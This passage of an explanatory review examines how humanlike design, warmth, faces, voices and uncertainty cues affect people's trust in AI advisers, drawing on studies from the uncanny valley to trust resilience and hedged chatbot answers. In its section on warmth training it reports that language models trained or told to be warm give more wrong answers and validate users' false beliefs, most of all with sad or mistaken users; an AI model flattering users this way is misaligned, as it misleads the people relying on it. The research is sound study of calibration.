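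People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. Those who trusted it more also tended to be more dependent on it. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, however, so these correlations do not prove that heavy use caused the harm; lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more often. The qualities the researchers did assign, including the engaging voice, had no effect as clear or consistent as these correlations. Laura's friendlier manner likewise changed less than its designers had hoped. Neither trial tested whether people accept more false statements from a system after knowing it for a long time, which would matter most for calibration.

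A University of Kansas study connects humanlike voices in assistants like Siri and Alexa with another kind of misplaced trust. The researchers surveyed 277 users, and KU News described the results in *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026). People who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and people who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. The link between humanlike qualities and lower perceived risk was indirect, mainly through enjoyment.

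The headline is stronger than the evidence. The researchers did not assign some people an assistant with a humanlike voice and others one with a robotic voice, so people who already liked their assistant may have rated it as both more human and safer. A survey of perceived risk also doesn't show that anyone behaved less carefully, for example by disclosing a password.

The suggested mechanism is still plausible, and it matters because enjoying a conversation doesn't change where the recording goes. Kadambi and colleagues point out that people may tell more to an AI they consider a friend, although the information goes to a company or operator. Ellie's interviewees opened up because they thought no human was observing them. Users of a commercial assistant may feel the same privacy, and a pleasant voice may strengthen that feeling, even though the operator keeps a record of the whole conversation.

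### Training a model to be warmer

Researchers could change Rea's and Laura's manner without changing the information they gave. They added small talk to Rea's script but kept the facts about the apartments the same. Laura's users received the same educational material whether Laura was friendly or businesslike. Any difference in trust therefore came from the manner. A language model produces its manner and its answers together, so changing one can change the other.

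Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two Llama models, a Mistral model and a Qwen model. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. The researchers then asked the original and warm models the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

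The original models answered between 4% and 35% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the model and subject. Warm training increased errors in every subject.

| Questions | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |
| Average, after allowing for differences between models and subjects | 7.43 |

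The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but the average on plain questions was 7.43 points, which is still large. A user who accepted every reply would accept about seven more false answers per hundred questions from the warm model, even if its friendliness did not affect their trust.

The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. It shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. The warm models did worst with users who were upset and mistaken, who may be especially likely to want a warm assistant. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives as an example the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warmer one might reply that coughing is "an interesting response" and discuss it approvingly.

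Further tests ruled out some simpler explanations. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so additional training alone did not make models much less accurate. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in error rate only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

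The result depends partly on what the researchers counted as warmth. Their warm style included empathy, informal wording and "validating language", and a model that learns to validate feelings may also learn to validate false beliefs. A different kind of warmth, such as patience or good humour, might do less damage. GPT-4o might also have softened some facts while rewriting the replies, and the researchers checked only 50 of them by hand. The models are older than the current generation, and large developers may use more careful training methods. But the effect appeared in all five models, and the smaller companies that build companion chatbots can easily use the same simple training method.

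When Ibrahim and colleagues told three of the original models to be warm instead of training them to be, accuracy fell by a smaller amount and less consistently. But when the question contained a false belief, the drop reached 14 points for the Qwen model and 12 for the larger Llama. An operator could therefore make an assistant less accurate with an instruction that seems to concern only its tone.

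In the sycophancy experiments, rewording a fixed verdict more warmly hardly changed how persuasive it was. Training a model to be warm, however, can change the verdict itself. People who learned to rely on the original model would then rely too much on the new one, even if they trusted it no more than before.

Making a model warmer need not always make it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding models for warmth and accuracy together, or training them on examples of kind disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They have not yet tested either method.

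## The uncanny valley: do almost-human characters lose trust?

The uncanny valley is a proposed drop in people's liking for a robot or computer character that looks almost, but not quite, human. If trust falls along with liking, a nearly human face could make people rely too little on a good system. In one investment game, people entrusted less money to eerie-looking robots. But in most studies people rate pictures and videos, which provides little evidence about whether they would reject an eerie character's advice. The best digital faces no longer seem to cause this drop in liking.

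### Mori's curve

Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed the idea in 1970 in an obscure Japanese journal. The English phrase "uncanny valley" first appeared in a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt, according to *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012).

*The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the English translation that Mori authorised, plots affinity against human likeness. An industrial robot sits near the origin, with little of either. The line rises to a first peak just past a toy robot with a face, arms and legs, then drops below zero into the valley. Near the bottom is a realistic prosthetic hand, whose cold, limp grip shocks anyone who shakes it thinking it is real. The line then climbs steeply to a second, higher peak, which represents a healthy person. Movement makes the peaks higher and the valley deeper. A robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had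 29 pairs of artificial face muscles for smiling, but its smile turned creepy at half speed.

Mori based the curve on examples like these, not on measurements. He advised designers to aim for the first peak rather than risk the valley. As a model, he offered a wooden hand made by a carver of Buddha statues, which nobody would mistake for flesh. *No Place for Robots* criticises later writers for treating his hypothesis almost as a law of nature. The meaning of the vertical axis is also uncertain. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) points out that Mori's word for it, *shinwakan*, has no direct English equivalent. Translators have chosen affinity, familiarity, warmth and likability, none of which is the same as trust.

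### Robot faces in an investment game

Maya Mathur and David Reichling (2016) tested both liking and trust. They collected pictures of 80 real robots' faces, ranging from completely mechanical to almost indistinguishable from a human's. People's likability ratings roughly followed Mori's curve.

Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over "Uncanny Valley"* explains that the researchers measured trust with a trust game. Participants sent imaginary money to each robot, hoping to get more back, and expected a real bonus if they did well.

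People sent less money to robots in the uncanny valley. The drop was smaller for money than for liking, and the amount also depended on the robot's expression. The valley appeared again in a set of six faces that differed only in how mechanical or human they looked.

This is some of the best evidence that eeriness affects behaviour as well as opinions. It does not show that participants were right to be cautious, because they had only a picture to go on, and a robot's appearance doesn't indicate how much it will return. If the eerie robots would have returned as much as the others, participants trusted them too little.

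### Three explanations

One explanation for the uncanny valley is that the figure's features conflict, as when an otherwise human face has artificial eyes. Another is that people struggle to decide whether the figure is human and find the uncertainty unpleasant. A third is that people feel uneasy when a machine seems to have a mind, whatever it looks like.

Mathur, Reichling and colleagues (2020), in *Uncanny but not confusing*, tested the explanation based on uncertainty. At six colleges and universities in four countries, 358 people saw 122 robot faces and 60 human ones and clicked "robot" or "human" as fast as they could. Software tracked the mouse, because undecided people tend to waver between the two buttons. The same people rated how human and how likable each face was in separate sessions about a week apart.

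The ratings again produced a clear valley. If uncertainty caused it, the least likable faces should have been the hardest to classify as robot or human, but they were not. A statistical test also did not support the idea that confusion accounted for the dislike.

The curve also had a different shape from Mori's. The least likable faces were nearer the mechanical end of the scale than the human end, so "almost human" describes them poorly. People still moderately disliked the robots at the first peak, which weakens Mori's advice to aim for that peak, at least for faces.

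Evidence is mixed on whether machines that seem to have minds are eerie. *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* (2025) summarises an experiment by Yin and colleagues with 80 people, in which characters that expressed feelings of their own, such as hunger, seemed more uncanny than characters that recognised the user's hunger. Stein and colleagues showed 134 people agents with either a humanlike body or a text interface, run by either a simple algorithm or a complex AI. But according to Alipour and colleagues, a humanlike body with a simple algorithm was especially eerie in that study. This eeriness seems to come more from a conflict between appearance and ability than from a fear of machines with minds. It also did not make people significantly less interested in using the agent again.

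### Human faces with artificial voices

Gong and Nass (2007) directly tested conflicting features in *When a Talking-Face Computer Agent is Half-Human and Half-Humanoid*. They filmed a drama student for the human face and voice, and used Baldi, a computer-animated head, for the artificial face and a speech synthesiser for the artificial voice. For the version with a human face and an artificial voice, the student learned to move his lips in time with the synthesiser.

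Eighty students each met a character with one of the four combinations. The character asked them nine intimate questions, such as what they felt most guilty about, and they typed their answers. The table averages the published results for men and women.

| Face and voice | Trust (1–7) | Words per answer | Seconds to judge each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face, human voice | 4.96 | 17.7 | 4.2 |
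| Human face, artificial voice | 4.35 | 11.2 | 5.1 |
| Artificial face, human voice | 4.30 | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Artificial face, artificial voice | 4.96 | 11.3 | 4.2 |

Students trusted the interviewers less when the face and voice were mismatched, one human and the other artificial, and took almost a second longer to answer each questionnaire item about them. Everybody could tell which faces and voices were human, so doubt about this cannot explain the result. Students said they trusted the wholly artificial interviewer as much as the filmed man. A more human voice therefore made students trust Baldi less, even though synthetic speech at the time was less clear and less pleasant.

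Gong and Nass also treated longer answers as a sign of trust, but this evidence is weaker. With the human face, answers averaged over six words shorter when the voice was artificial. With Baldi's face, answers averaged only 2.3 words longer with the matching artificial voice than with the human voice. That difference is not statistically significant (p is about .13, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations). Students wrote much more to the filmed man than to the wholly artificial interviewer, even though they said they trusted both equally.

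Women found the mismatched interviewers stranger and more disturbing than the matched ones, while men's ratings showed no significant effect of this kind. Each combination had only ten men and ten women, so the size of that difference is uncertain. The experiment supports the idea that mismatches reduce trust, but it doesn't test Mori's curve because Baldi was obviously artificial.

A mismatch between face and voice may help explain why people were guarded with the talking face that Sproull and colleagues tested in 1996. Gong and Nass point out that it combined a real person's face, captured on video, with a synthetic voice. People may have been reacting to this combination rather than to the presence of a face.

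In a second experiment, another 80 students listened to the same four characters reading short book reviews. Students again took longer to judge the mismatched characters, and women again disliked them. But with either face, students who heard the human voice understood the reviews better, thought more highly of them and were more interested in the books, because that voice was easier to follow. When people need information from a character, clear speech can matter more than a face that matches the voice.

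Alipour and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Alimardani and colleagues in which a mismatch between an agent's voice and appearance changed how humanlike it seemed but had no significant effect on trust. Alimardani and colleagues suggested that the quality of the agent's recommendations mattered more. The 2007 result therefore doesn't reliably apply to every kind of agent or task.

### How often the effect appears

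*The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents*, a review published in 2025, covers 29 studies in which people interacted with a character instead of just watching it. It lists eight as confirming the effect and the other 21 as unclear. Many of the unclear studies had other aims and measured only how attractive the character was, so these counts don't mean that about a quarter of such characters are uncanny.

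Some of the eight confirmations are also doubtful. In one, people found a celebrity's likeness less uncanny when it was hyper-realistic than when it was a cartoon. In another, children reacted worst to a Muppet that resembled neither a human nor any existing animal. Neither result shows a drop in liking just short of full human likeness. Researchers need to test at least three levels of human likeness to find a valley, and some methodologists ask for five, but many experiments compare only two.

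All 29 studies used questionnaires or single-item ratings. Seven added measures of behaviour, such as how long people looked at the character. The average interaction lasted 11 minutes, and no study followed people over time. The review rated the quality of 17 studies as weak and 12 as moderate.

Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of uncanniness and trust, including related measures such as perceived competence and willingness to use an agent. Forty-one of the studies tested whether the two were connected.

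| Result reported | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Uncanniness directly affected trust or a related measure | 17 |
| The effect was indirect or depended on something else | 24 |
| Uncanniness had no effect | 10 |

The numbers add up to more than 41 because ten studies reported both direct and conditional effects. The reviewers accepted each study's own interpretation of its results, so the table probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

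The loss of trust in almost-human robots varied with the robot's role and the person's age. In a study of 505 people by Jung and colleagues, an almost-human robot lost less trust when it was presented as a tutor than as a hotel receptionist. Tu and colleagues found a dip in trust among younger and middle-aged adults, but people aged 60 to 87 showed no dip and trusted robots more the more humanlike they were. A designer who tests a face only on students could easily misjudge how older users will respond to it.

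### From ratings to reliance

These studies provide little evidence about reliance. In 46 of the 53, researchers measured trust or related outcomes only through self-report. In about four-fifths, participants looked at pictures, videos or transcripts without interacting with the agent. According to Alipour and colleagues, no study directly measured trust through behaviour during a live interaction.

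Self-reports are a particular problem here because someone who has just called a face creepy may rate it lower on every other question too. A low trust score could then measure little more than dislike. The same review describes research by Kulms and Kopp in which people said they trusted a more humanlike agent more, but whether they took its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was.

Dai and MacDorman tested whether people are less willing to take advice from a doctor who looks eerie. The 441 participants had a virtual consultation with a doctor who had either a good or a poor bedside manner and appeared in one of five versions, including a real person, a cartoon and a 3D animation. Before the consultation, people found the 3D-animated doctor eerier than the cartoon or the real one. Eeriness did not significantly change how competent they thought the doctor was or whether they intended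 to follow the advice. The doctor's manner had more influence. The study had too few participants to rule out a modest effect of appearance, and it measured intentions, not what patients did afterwards.

First impressions can also fade. Paetzel-Prüsmann and Castellano gave a robot a blended face meant to look uncanny, and 48 people played a guessing game with it. Their discomfort fell after the robot's two-minute introduction, and they thought it more competent after the game. Some who had first described it as "dead or not real" later found it alive and relatable. The robot caused only mild discomfort at first, so people might not warm as easily to a more disturbing one. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that people's ratings of a photograph predict how they will treat an assistant they use every day.

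### Photorealistic digital humans

Baldi and the robots in these experiments looked obviously artificial or visibly imperfect. Graphics have since improved, and the evidence on realistic characters has become more favourable, though not consistently. In *Facing the Artificial* (2020), a realistic avatar lowered people's ratings of trustworthiness, whether they believed an AI or a person controlled it. In *Have We Crossed the Uncanny Valley?*, Seymour, Yuan and colleagues (2021) reported that people who watched an interview found a highly realistic avatar more trustworthy than a less realistic one, and concluded that real-time graphics could now cross the valley.

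That conclusion was premature. Alipour and colleagues note that the participants came from SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference whose attendees may be unusually impressed by good rendering. The study also had no random assignment, and the avatars' speaking styles or personalities may have affected the ratings.

*Less Artificial, More Intelligent* (Seymour, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on digital humans for customer service. Most people who used a commercial digital human found it uncanny or robotic, or had trouble conversing with it. Participants felt more affinity for it than for a chatbot but otherwise judged the two similarly.

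The researchers then had a person secretly operate a more advanced digital human, while participants believed that an AI controlled it. Participants still preferred a human agent on a video call, but after the researchers accounted for differences in visual quality, they found no evidence of a difference between the two. This suggests that much of the remaining disadvantage comes from imperfect images and clumsy conversation, which developers can improve, rather than from a fixed aversion to artificial people. The tasks were simple, though, and the result does not prove that people trust digital humans and real ones equally.

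Making a digital human look more realistic may expose faults in its behaviour. Bae and colleagues surveyed 280 people who had watched videos of two kinds of digital human. The more advanced kind did not look eerie, but its behaviour was still not fully convincing. A face that looks human leads people to expect human timing, expressions and understanding, so even a convincing face can conflict with how the character converses.

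### Faces that AI generates

The valley can disappear completely in still photographs. In *AI-Synthesized Faces Are Indistinguishable from Real Faces and More Trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked people to tell real faces from generated ones. Participants were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Other participants rated how trustworthy the faces looked on a seven-point scale, giving the generated faces an average of 4.82 and the real ones 4.48.

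The researchers suggested that generated faces look more like an average face, which people tend to find more trustworthy. The difference in trust ratings is small, and judging a stranger's photograph is very different from taking advice. Still, the result is the opposite of what designers feared in 1970. A company can now give its assistant a face that looks slightly more trustworthy than a real employee's, regardless of how good the assistant's answers are.

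Companies can also use a face that customers already know. In *Celebrity-as-a-Service*, Yuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied digital twins of celebrities that talk directly to customers. They point out that a twin does not make the AI or human agent behind it any more capable. If a customer believes its answers more because of the famous face, that extra trust is misplaced.

### Text and voice from language models

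Most research on the uncanny valley concerns faces and bodies. Of the 53 studies in Alipour and colleagues' review, only two used chatbots and two used voice-only agents. In Kühne and colleagues' research on speech, the most humanlike voices did not consistently make people uneasy or less trusting.

The three explanations lead to different predictions about language-model assistants. If doubt about whether something is human causes the unease, a clearly labelled assistant should cause little, however human it sounds. If conflicting cues cause it, a natural voice that pauses in the wrong places could be more unsettling than a plain synthetic one. If machines that seem to have minds disturb people, the unease should start when an assistant talks about its own feelings, even in plain text.

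In the chatbot experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, trust did not fall as warmth made the chatbot seem more human. This is indirect evidence against an uncanny valley within the range they tested. The result may not apply to an assistant that claims to be hungry or lonely, because a chatbot can be friendly without claiming any experiences of its own.

### Did discomfort work as a warning?

Mori suspected that the eerie sensation was part of an instinct for self-preservation, which protects people from nearby dangers such as corpses and members of other species. He admitted he had not thought deeply about it. Eeriness may also have protected people from trusting machines too much. Characters with stiff faces usually had limited abilities, so an uneasy user may have been right to be careful. If so, better rendering would remove a useful warning without making the system more reliable.

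The experiments described here do not test this hypothesis, but the commercial digital humans in Seymour and colleagues' 2025 study fit its first assumption. They looked uncanny to some users and had trouble holding a conversation. This link between appearance and ability does not hold for language models, because a developer can put a flawless face on a model that still gets facts wrong.

The evidence is weaker for the other assumption, that people act on their discomfort. They did in Mathur and Reichling's game, where they had only a picture to judge by. But in Dai and MacDorman's consultation, an eerier doctor did not make people significantly less willing to follow the advice.

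An eerie face could do harm even if people heeded it as a warning. If it cancelled the effect of the friendlier persona in the worked example at the start, the discriminating user would make slightly better decisions, but the wary user would make much worse ones, again rejecting half of the right answers. This is because an eerie face makes people warier of every answer equally, whereas a useful warning would appear mainly when the answer was likely to be wrong.

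## Advisers that make mistakes: trust resilience and cues that signal uncertainty

Some experiments, unlike those with Herman and Laura, tested how people respond when an adviser fails. In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser, Monfort and colleagues reported that people lost trust in a steadily worsening adviser more slowly if it was humanlike. They called this trust resilience. A later replication found little evidence of it, and losing trust slowly is an advantage only if the adviser is still good. A humanlike cue did more to calibrate trust in another experiment, where an aid's tone of voice indicated which answers to doubt. Language models can give a similar signal with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". In one experiment, such phrases led people to accept fewer wrong medical answers, but also slightly fewer right ones.

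### Trust in a failing adviser

De Visser and colleagues wanted to reconcile the CASA thesis with the rival view, from automation research, that people respond to machines differently from how they respond to other people. They thought the response might depend on how humanlike the machine was. In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable.

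People trusted a computer more than a person at first but lost that trust faster, according to a summary in Moradinezhad and Solovey's *Investigating Trust in Interaction with Inconsistent Embodied Virtual Agents* (2021). One possible reason is that people expect a machine, unlike a person, to be nearly perfect, so its errors disappoint them more.

The differences between advisers grew when participants faced more uncertainty. People who can't tell whether an answer is right have less evidence about the adviser's performance, so they may rely more on their general idea of such advisers. If so, humanlike cues could matter more for language-model assistants, because people often ask them about things they can't easily check.

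Humanlike attempts at repair, such as apologising for an error, largely removed the differences between the advisers. A designer who wants users to forgive mistakes may therefore not need to give the adviser a face, since a plain computer can apologise too.

Early accuracy can also protect trust in an adviser that has no humanlike cues. Moradinezhad and Solovey describe research on a travel information system whose accuracy changed over time. If the system was accurate at first, people could go on trusting and following it as its accuracy fell. If it was inaccurate at first, they could find it hard to trust even after it improved.

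### When forgiving an error makes sense

Whether resilience helps depends on how much an error reveals about the adviser. Suppose a user can answer 70% of questions correctly alone. The adviser is normally right 95% of the time, but there is a 1% chance that it has developed a fault that lowers its accuracy to 40%. A faulty adviser is wrong 60% of the time and a sound one 5%, so the faulty one is 12 times as likely to get a given question wrong.

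By Bayes' rule, one error raises the odds of a fault from 1:99 to 12:99, a probability of about 11%. The next answer still has an 89% chance of being right, so the user should keep accepting the advice. A second error in a row raises the odds to 144:99, or about 59%. The next answer then has only a 62% chance of being right, so the user would do better alone.

Users get more answers wrong when they trust a sound adviser too little or a faulty one too much. Someone who gives up on a sound adviser after one error and ignores its next 20 answers will get about 14 right instead of 19. Someone who accepts 20 more answers from a faulty adviser will get about 8 right instead of 14. An avatar's face doesn't change these numbers, so it is no reason to forgive a second error that the user would not forgive from a plain computer.

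In de Visser and colleagues' experiments, the advice got worse over time. People who quickly lost trust in the computer were therefore responding correctly, and they had also trusted it more at the start, when its advice was best. Trust seems to have followed reliability more closely for the plain computer than for the humanlike advisers.

Resilient trust would have been more useful in a camouflage experiment that Moradinezhad and Solovey describe. People looked for a hidden soldier in a series of pictures, and some had an automated aid that made only half as many errors as they did. After seeing the aid make mistakes, most people chose to rely on themselves. The researchers then explained why the aid might sometimes be wrong, and people began to trust and use it again. But the explanation raised trust even when there was no guarantee that the aid deserved it.

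People lose more trust in a machine when it fails at something they find easy. Madhavan and colleagues tested an aid that was right 70% of the time. People trusted it less, and disagreed with it more often, if its errors came on easy targets than if they came on difficult ones. This reaction makes sense with a human expert, because someone who fails at an easy task will probably fail at harder ones. The same inference is less reliable for machines, because the tasks that are hard for them may differ from those that are hard for people.

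### A replication with foreign words

Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, set out to replicate the 2016 finding with a vocabulary exercise. For each of 96 foreign words, sixty participants guessed the meaning, saw an adviser's recommendation, rated their trust in it and made a final choice. Every participant worked with four advisers: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advisers' reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then to 50% and finally to 0%. Some participants first watched a video introducing the advisers.

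Trust declined differently for different advisers, but the researchers found little evidence of resilience in any of them.

This was partly a conceptual replication, because Hapsari and colleagues replaced the avatar with a robot and a smart speaker and gave all the advisers a teaching role. Those changes might explain a weaker effect. But both studies included a human and a plain computer, and the difference in resilience should have been clearest between those two.

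The vocabulary exercise may also have made resilience hard to detect. If the researchers divided the words evenly, each participant saw only six words from each adviser at each level of reliability. Participants worked with all four advisers, and watching one become useless could have made them suspicious of the others.

Moradinezhad and Solovey found that trust in an adviser depends on the other advisers a person has worked with. In their experiment, 35 people answered quiz questions while an animated character reacted to the possible answers with different facial expressions. A cooperative character gave the right answer its most positive expression 80% of the time, and an uncooperative one did so 20% of the time. People trusted a cooperative character more if they had also worked with an uncooperative one than if both their characters were cooperative.

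Sixty people are too few to rule out a small resilience effect. But designers can no longer assume that people will keep trusting a humanlike adviser when its advice gets worse.

### Forgiveness, blame and apologies

People may also be harsher on a humanlike adviser. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's online magazine, argues that when an AI fails people, they feel more betrayed if it seems to make its own decisions.

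A more recent study by Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (2026), gives some support to this idea. Fifty young men talked and made decisions with Pepper, the humanoid robot that also appeared in the politeness research. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some of the men, and stayed still with the others. In both versions, errors such as interrupting or insisting on an illogical suggestion reduced the men's trust and the robot's influence on their decisions.

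The article's headline is therefore stronger than its results. Pepper's movements mainly affected the men's brain activity and hormone levels. When the moving robot made a mistake, activity rose in two brain regions, one that detects broken expectations and one that helps people work out what others intend. Levels of the hormone oxytocin also rose, and men with higher levels trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. The researchers concluded that a robot's mistake seems like a social offence if the robot is animated and a technical fault if it is motionless. Their interpretation needs testing in other groups, but lifelike movement clearly did not prevent errors from damaging trust.

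Low expectations may protect trust in an adviser better than a human appearance does. In *Who Is to Blame?* (2021), people trusted several virtual agents about equally before playing a game with them, but trusted a doglike agent the most after the agents failed in the game. The paper suggests that people had expected little of a dog, but acknowledges that the equal ratings beforehand fit this explanation poorly. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more*, measured trust by whether 31 people accepted recommendations in an air traffic control game. People trusted humanlike agents most when the agents had a low military rank.

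A system can also try to repair trust after it fails. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025) varied how an AI doctor behaved after a failure in an online consultation. Ratings of restored trust were 0.22 points higher when the doctor blamed itself instead of outside causes, and 0.22 points higher when it offered emotional support instead of information. A humanlike design added 0.31 points. These effects are small, roughly 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations.

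The experiment recorded what people said about trust, not whether they followed the doctor's next piece of advice. Self-blame and sympathy give a patient no information about whether that advice will be right, but an explanation could if it covered what had caused the error and when to expect another.

### A periscope and three voices

A warning before an error is more useful than an apology afterwards. Carter and colleagues tested such a warning in 2023 with 98 students at the University of Western Australia, who used a simulated submarine periscope to identify ships. Each of 96 pictures showed a warship or merchant ship on one of eight headings, near or far, in clear weather, haze or fog.

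An aid called SAM announced the ship's type and heading. The student could accept this answer or enter a different one, and then learned immediately whether the final answer was right. SAM was right about exactly half of the ships. It made no mistakes in clear weather, was wrong half the time in haze, and was always wrong in fog. When it was wrong, it misidentified either the type or the heading, never both.

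SAM appeared either as a humanoid robot or as a camera lens inspired by HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The researchers chose the robot from ten candidates because 50 people had judged it the most competent and trustworthy. SAM also had one of three voices, all made from recordings of the same man:

- The monotone voice did not rise or fall.
- The "meaningless" voice rose, as if asking a question, on either the type or the heading, and fell on the other. Chance decided which.
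- The "meaningful" voice fell on whatever SAM had got right and rose on whatever it had got wrong.

The researchers warned all the students that SAM struggled in haze and fog, especially with distant ships. They also taught those with the meaningful voice to recognise its signals. They excluded five students, some for failing attention checks and others for taking far too long, which left 93 to analyse.

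| Version of SAM | Rated humanlikeness | Trust questionnaire | Confidence in accepted answers (1–7) | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone voice | 0.93 | 4.55 | 4.99 | 2.06 |
| Meaningless inflection | 1.65 | 4.90 | 4.97 | 2.16 |
| Meaningful inflection | 2.02 | 5.39 | 5.79 | 4.54 |
| Camera lens | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.17 | 2.87 |
| Robot | 1.46 | 4.93 | 5.36 | 3.06 |

Someone with no general bias towards accepting or rejecting answers would accept about 85% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones at a d′ of 2.06 (the measure from the worked example at the start), and about 99% and 1% at a d′ of 4.54. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives lower scores for the meaningful voice in the first and last 16 trials (3.16 and 3.85), though these were still well above the other groups' scores.

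Both inflected voices used the same rising and falling tones, and students found both more humanlike than the monotone. But only the voice whose tones matched SAM's errors helped students decide which answers to accept, so sounding human did not by itself improve calibration.

SAM's appearance made no detectable difference to trust or calibration. For calibration, the data were about 3.7 times as likely if appearance had no effect as if it had one. This is weaker evidence that faces in general have no effect, because the students rated the robot no more humanlike than the lens, although 17 people who later saw both pictures rated the robot higher. SAM also had a man's name and voice in every version, so the experiment tested only what a picture added to those cues.

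### Why a warning worked better than a face

Carter and colleagues designed the experiment to test their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model. They define trust as a person's confidence that they can predict when a machine will fail. A user forms an expectation of how the machine will perform, compares it with what happens, and becomes more confident if the two match or less confident if they don't. Over time, the user learns the conditions in which the machine can be trusted.

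According to the model, high reliability alone produces brittle trust, because the user knows that errors are rare but not when to expect them. A humanlike appearance may raise expectations at first, but experience soon corrects them. Humanlike cues improve calibration only if they help the user predict errors. Carter and colleagues cite an experiment in which a semi-automated car showed uncertainty with a shrugging cartoon character. Drivers trusted the car more, but also calibrated their trust better and responded faster.

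The results over time fit the model. Students with the meaningful voice discriminated better at the end than at the beginning, while those with the other voices showed no clear improvement. With the meaningful voice, students' answers to the trust questionnaire also correlated with their discrimination (0.57). With meaningless inflections the correlation was zero, so students who said they trusted SAM were no better at using it.

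SAM was always right in clear weather and always wrong in fog, and it was right about 67% of near ships and 33% of distant ones. These published figures are possible only if, in haze, it was always right about near ships and always wrong about distant ones, which the paper does not discuss. A student who noticed the full pattern could have accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one, whatever the voice. The students with uninformative voices did little better than someone who accepted everything in clear weather, rejected everything in fog and guessed at random in haze, which would give a d′ of 1.93. Despite the initial warning and feedback on every ship, they didn't work out the full pattern. The meaningful voice gave students the same information in a form they could use at once.

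However, the meaningful voice signaled doubt about every error and never about anything correct, which no real system can do. The experiment also did not test the same warning without a humanlike cue. A red light beside the doubtful part of the answer might have worked just as well, as the model predicts.

### Liked more, followed less

Even if a humanlike manner gives no information about an adviser's errors, it may affect how much advice people accept. In several experiments, people were less likely to follow the advisers they liked more. The review *Mobile Health Interventions* describes a study by Lee and Nass in which students saw the opinions of fictional participants, each presented by a text box, a stick figure or a fully animated character. Students rated the animated character the most trustworthy and competent, but conformed most to the opinions in the text box.

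Sidney Scott-Sharoni found a similar pattern in four newer experiments, which Georgia Tech described in *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025). In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the AI, the less often they changed their answer. In the second, people considered moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them. They preferred a humanlike voice agent but followed a robotic one more.

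Scott-Sharoni attributes the difference to automation bias, the tendency to consider machines more objective than people. This explanation is consistent with de Visser and colleagues' experiments, in which people started out trusting the computer more. It also resembles the finding in the sycophancy research that people responded more strongly to approval from an adviser they considered objective.

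Her third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. People who played against a humanlike agent became less cooperative over time, while those facing a robotic one did not change. Scott-Sharoni had expected people to retaliate against a humanlike agent that let them down, which is closer to betrayal than to trust resilience. In the last experiment, which simulated a self-driving car, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

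Georgia Tech concludes that a robotic manner is better when safety depends on people complying, but that is true only when the system is right. Georgia Tech's account does not give separate figures for right and wrong advice, so people who followed the humanlike agent less may have been avoiding its mistakes, missing good advice or both. The trivia result is also a correlation between how humanlike people found the AI and how often they changed their answers, so another factor could explain it. For example, people who were confident in their own knowledge might have judged the AI differently and also had less reason to change their answers.

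*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a systematic review, found mixed results in experiments on humanlike design, which often had no effect on trust or affected it only under certain conditions.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A language model can put its uncertainty into words, so users don't need to learn what a tone means. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance*, tested whether this reduces reliance on wrong answers. Their 404 participants answered eight yes/no questions about medicine and could look anything up. Most also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which the researchers had collected in July 2023 and selected so that half were wrong.

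One group saw these answers with no hedging. Two other groups saw half of the answers hedged, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI. The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's, with d′ calculated from the published percentages.

| Group and type of answer | Match when AI was right | Match when AI was wrong | d′ |
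|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (matches by coincidence) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
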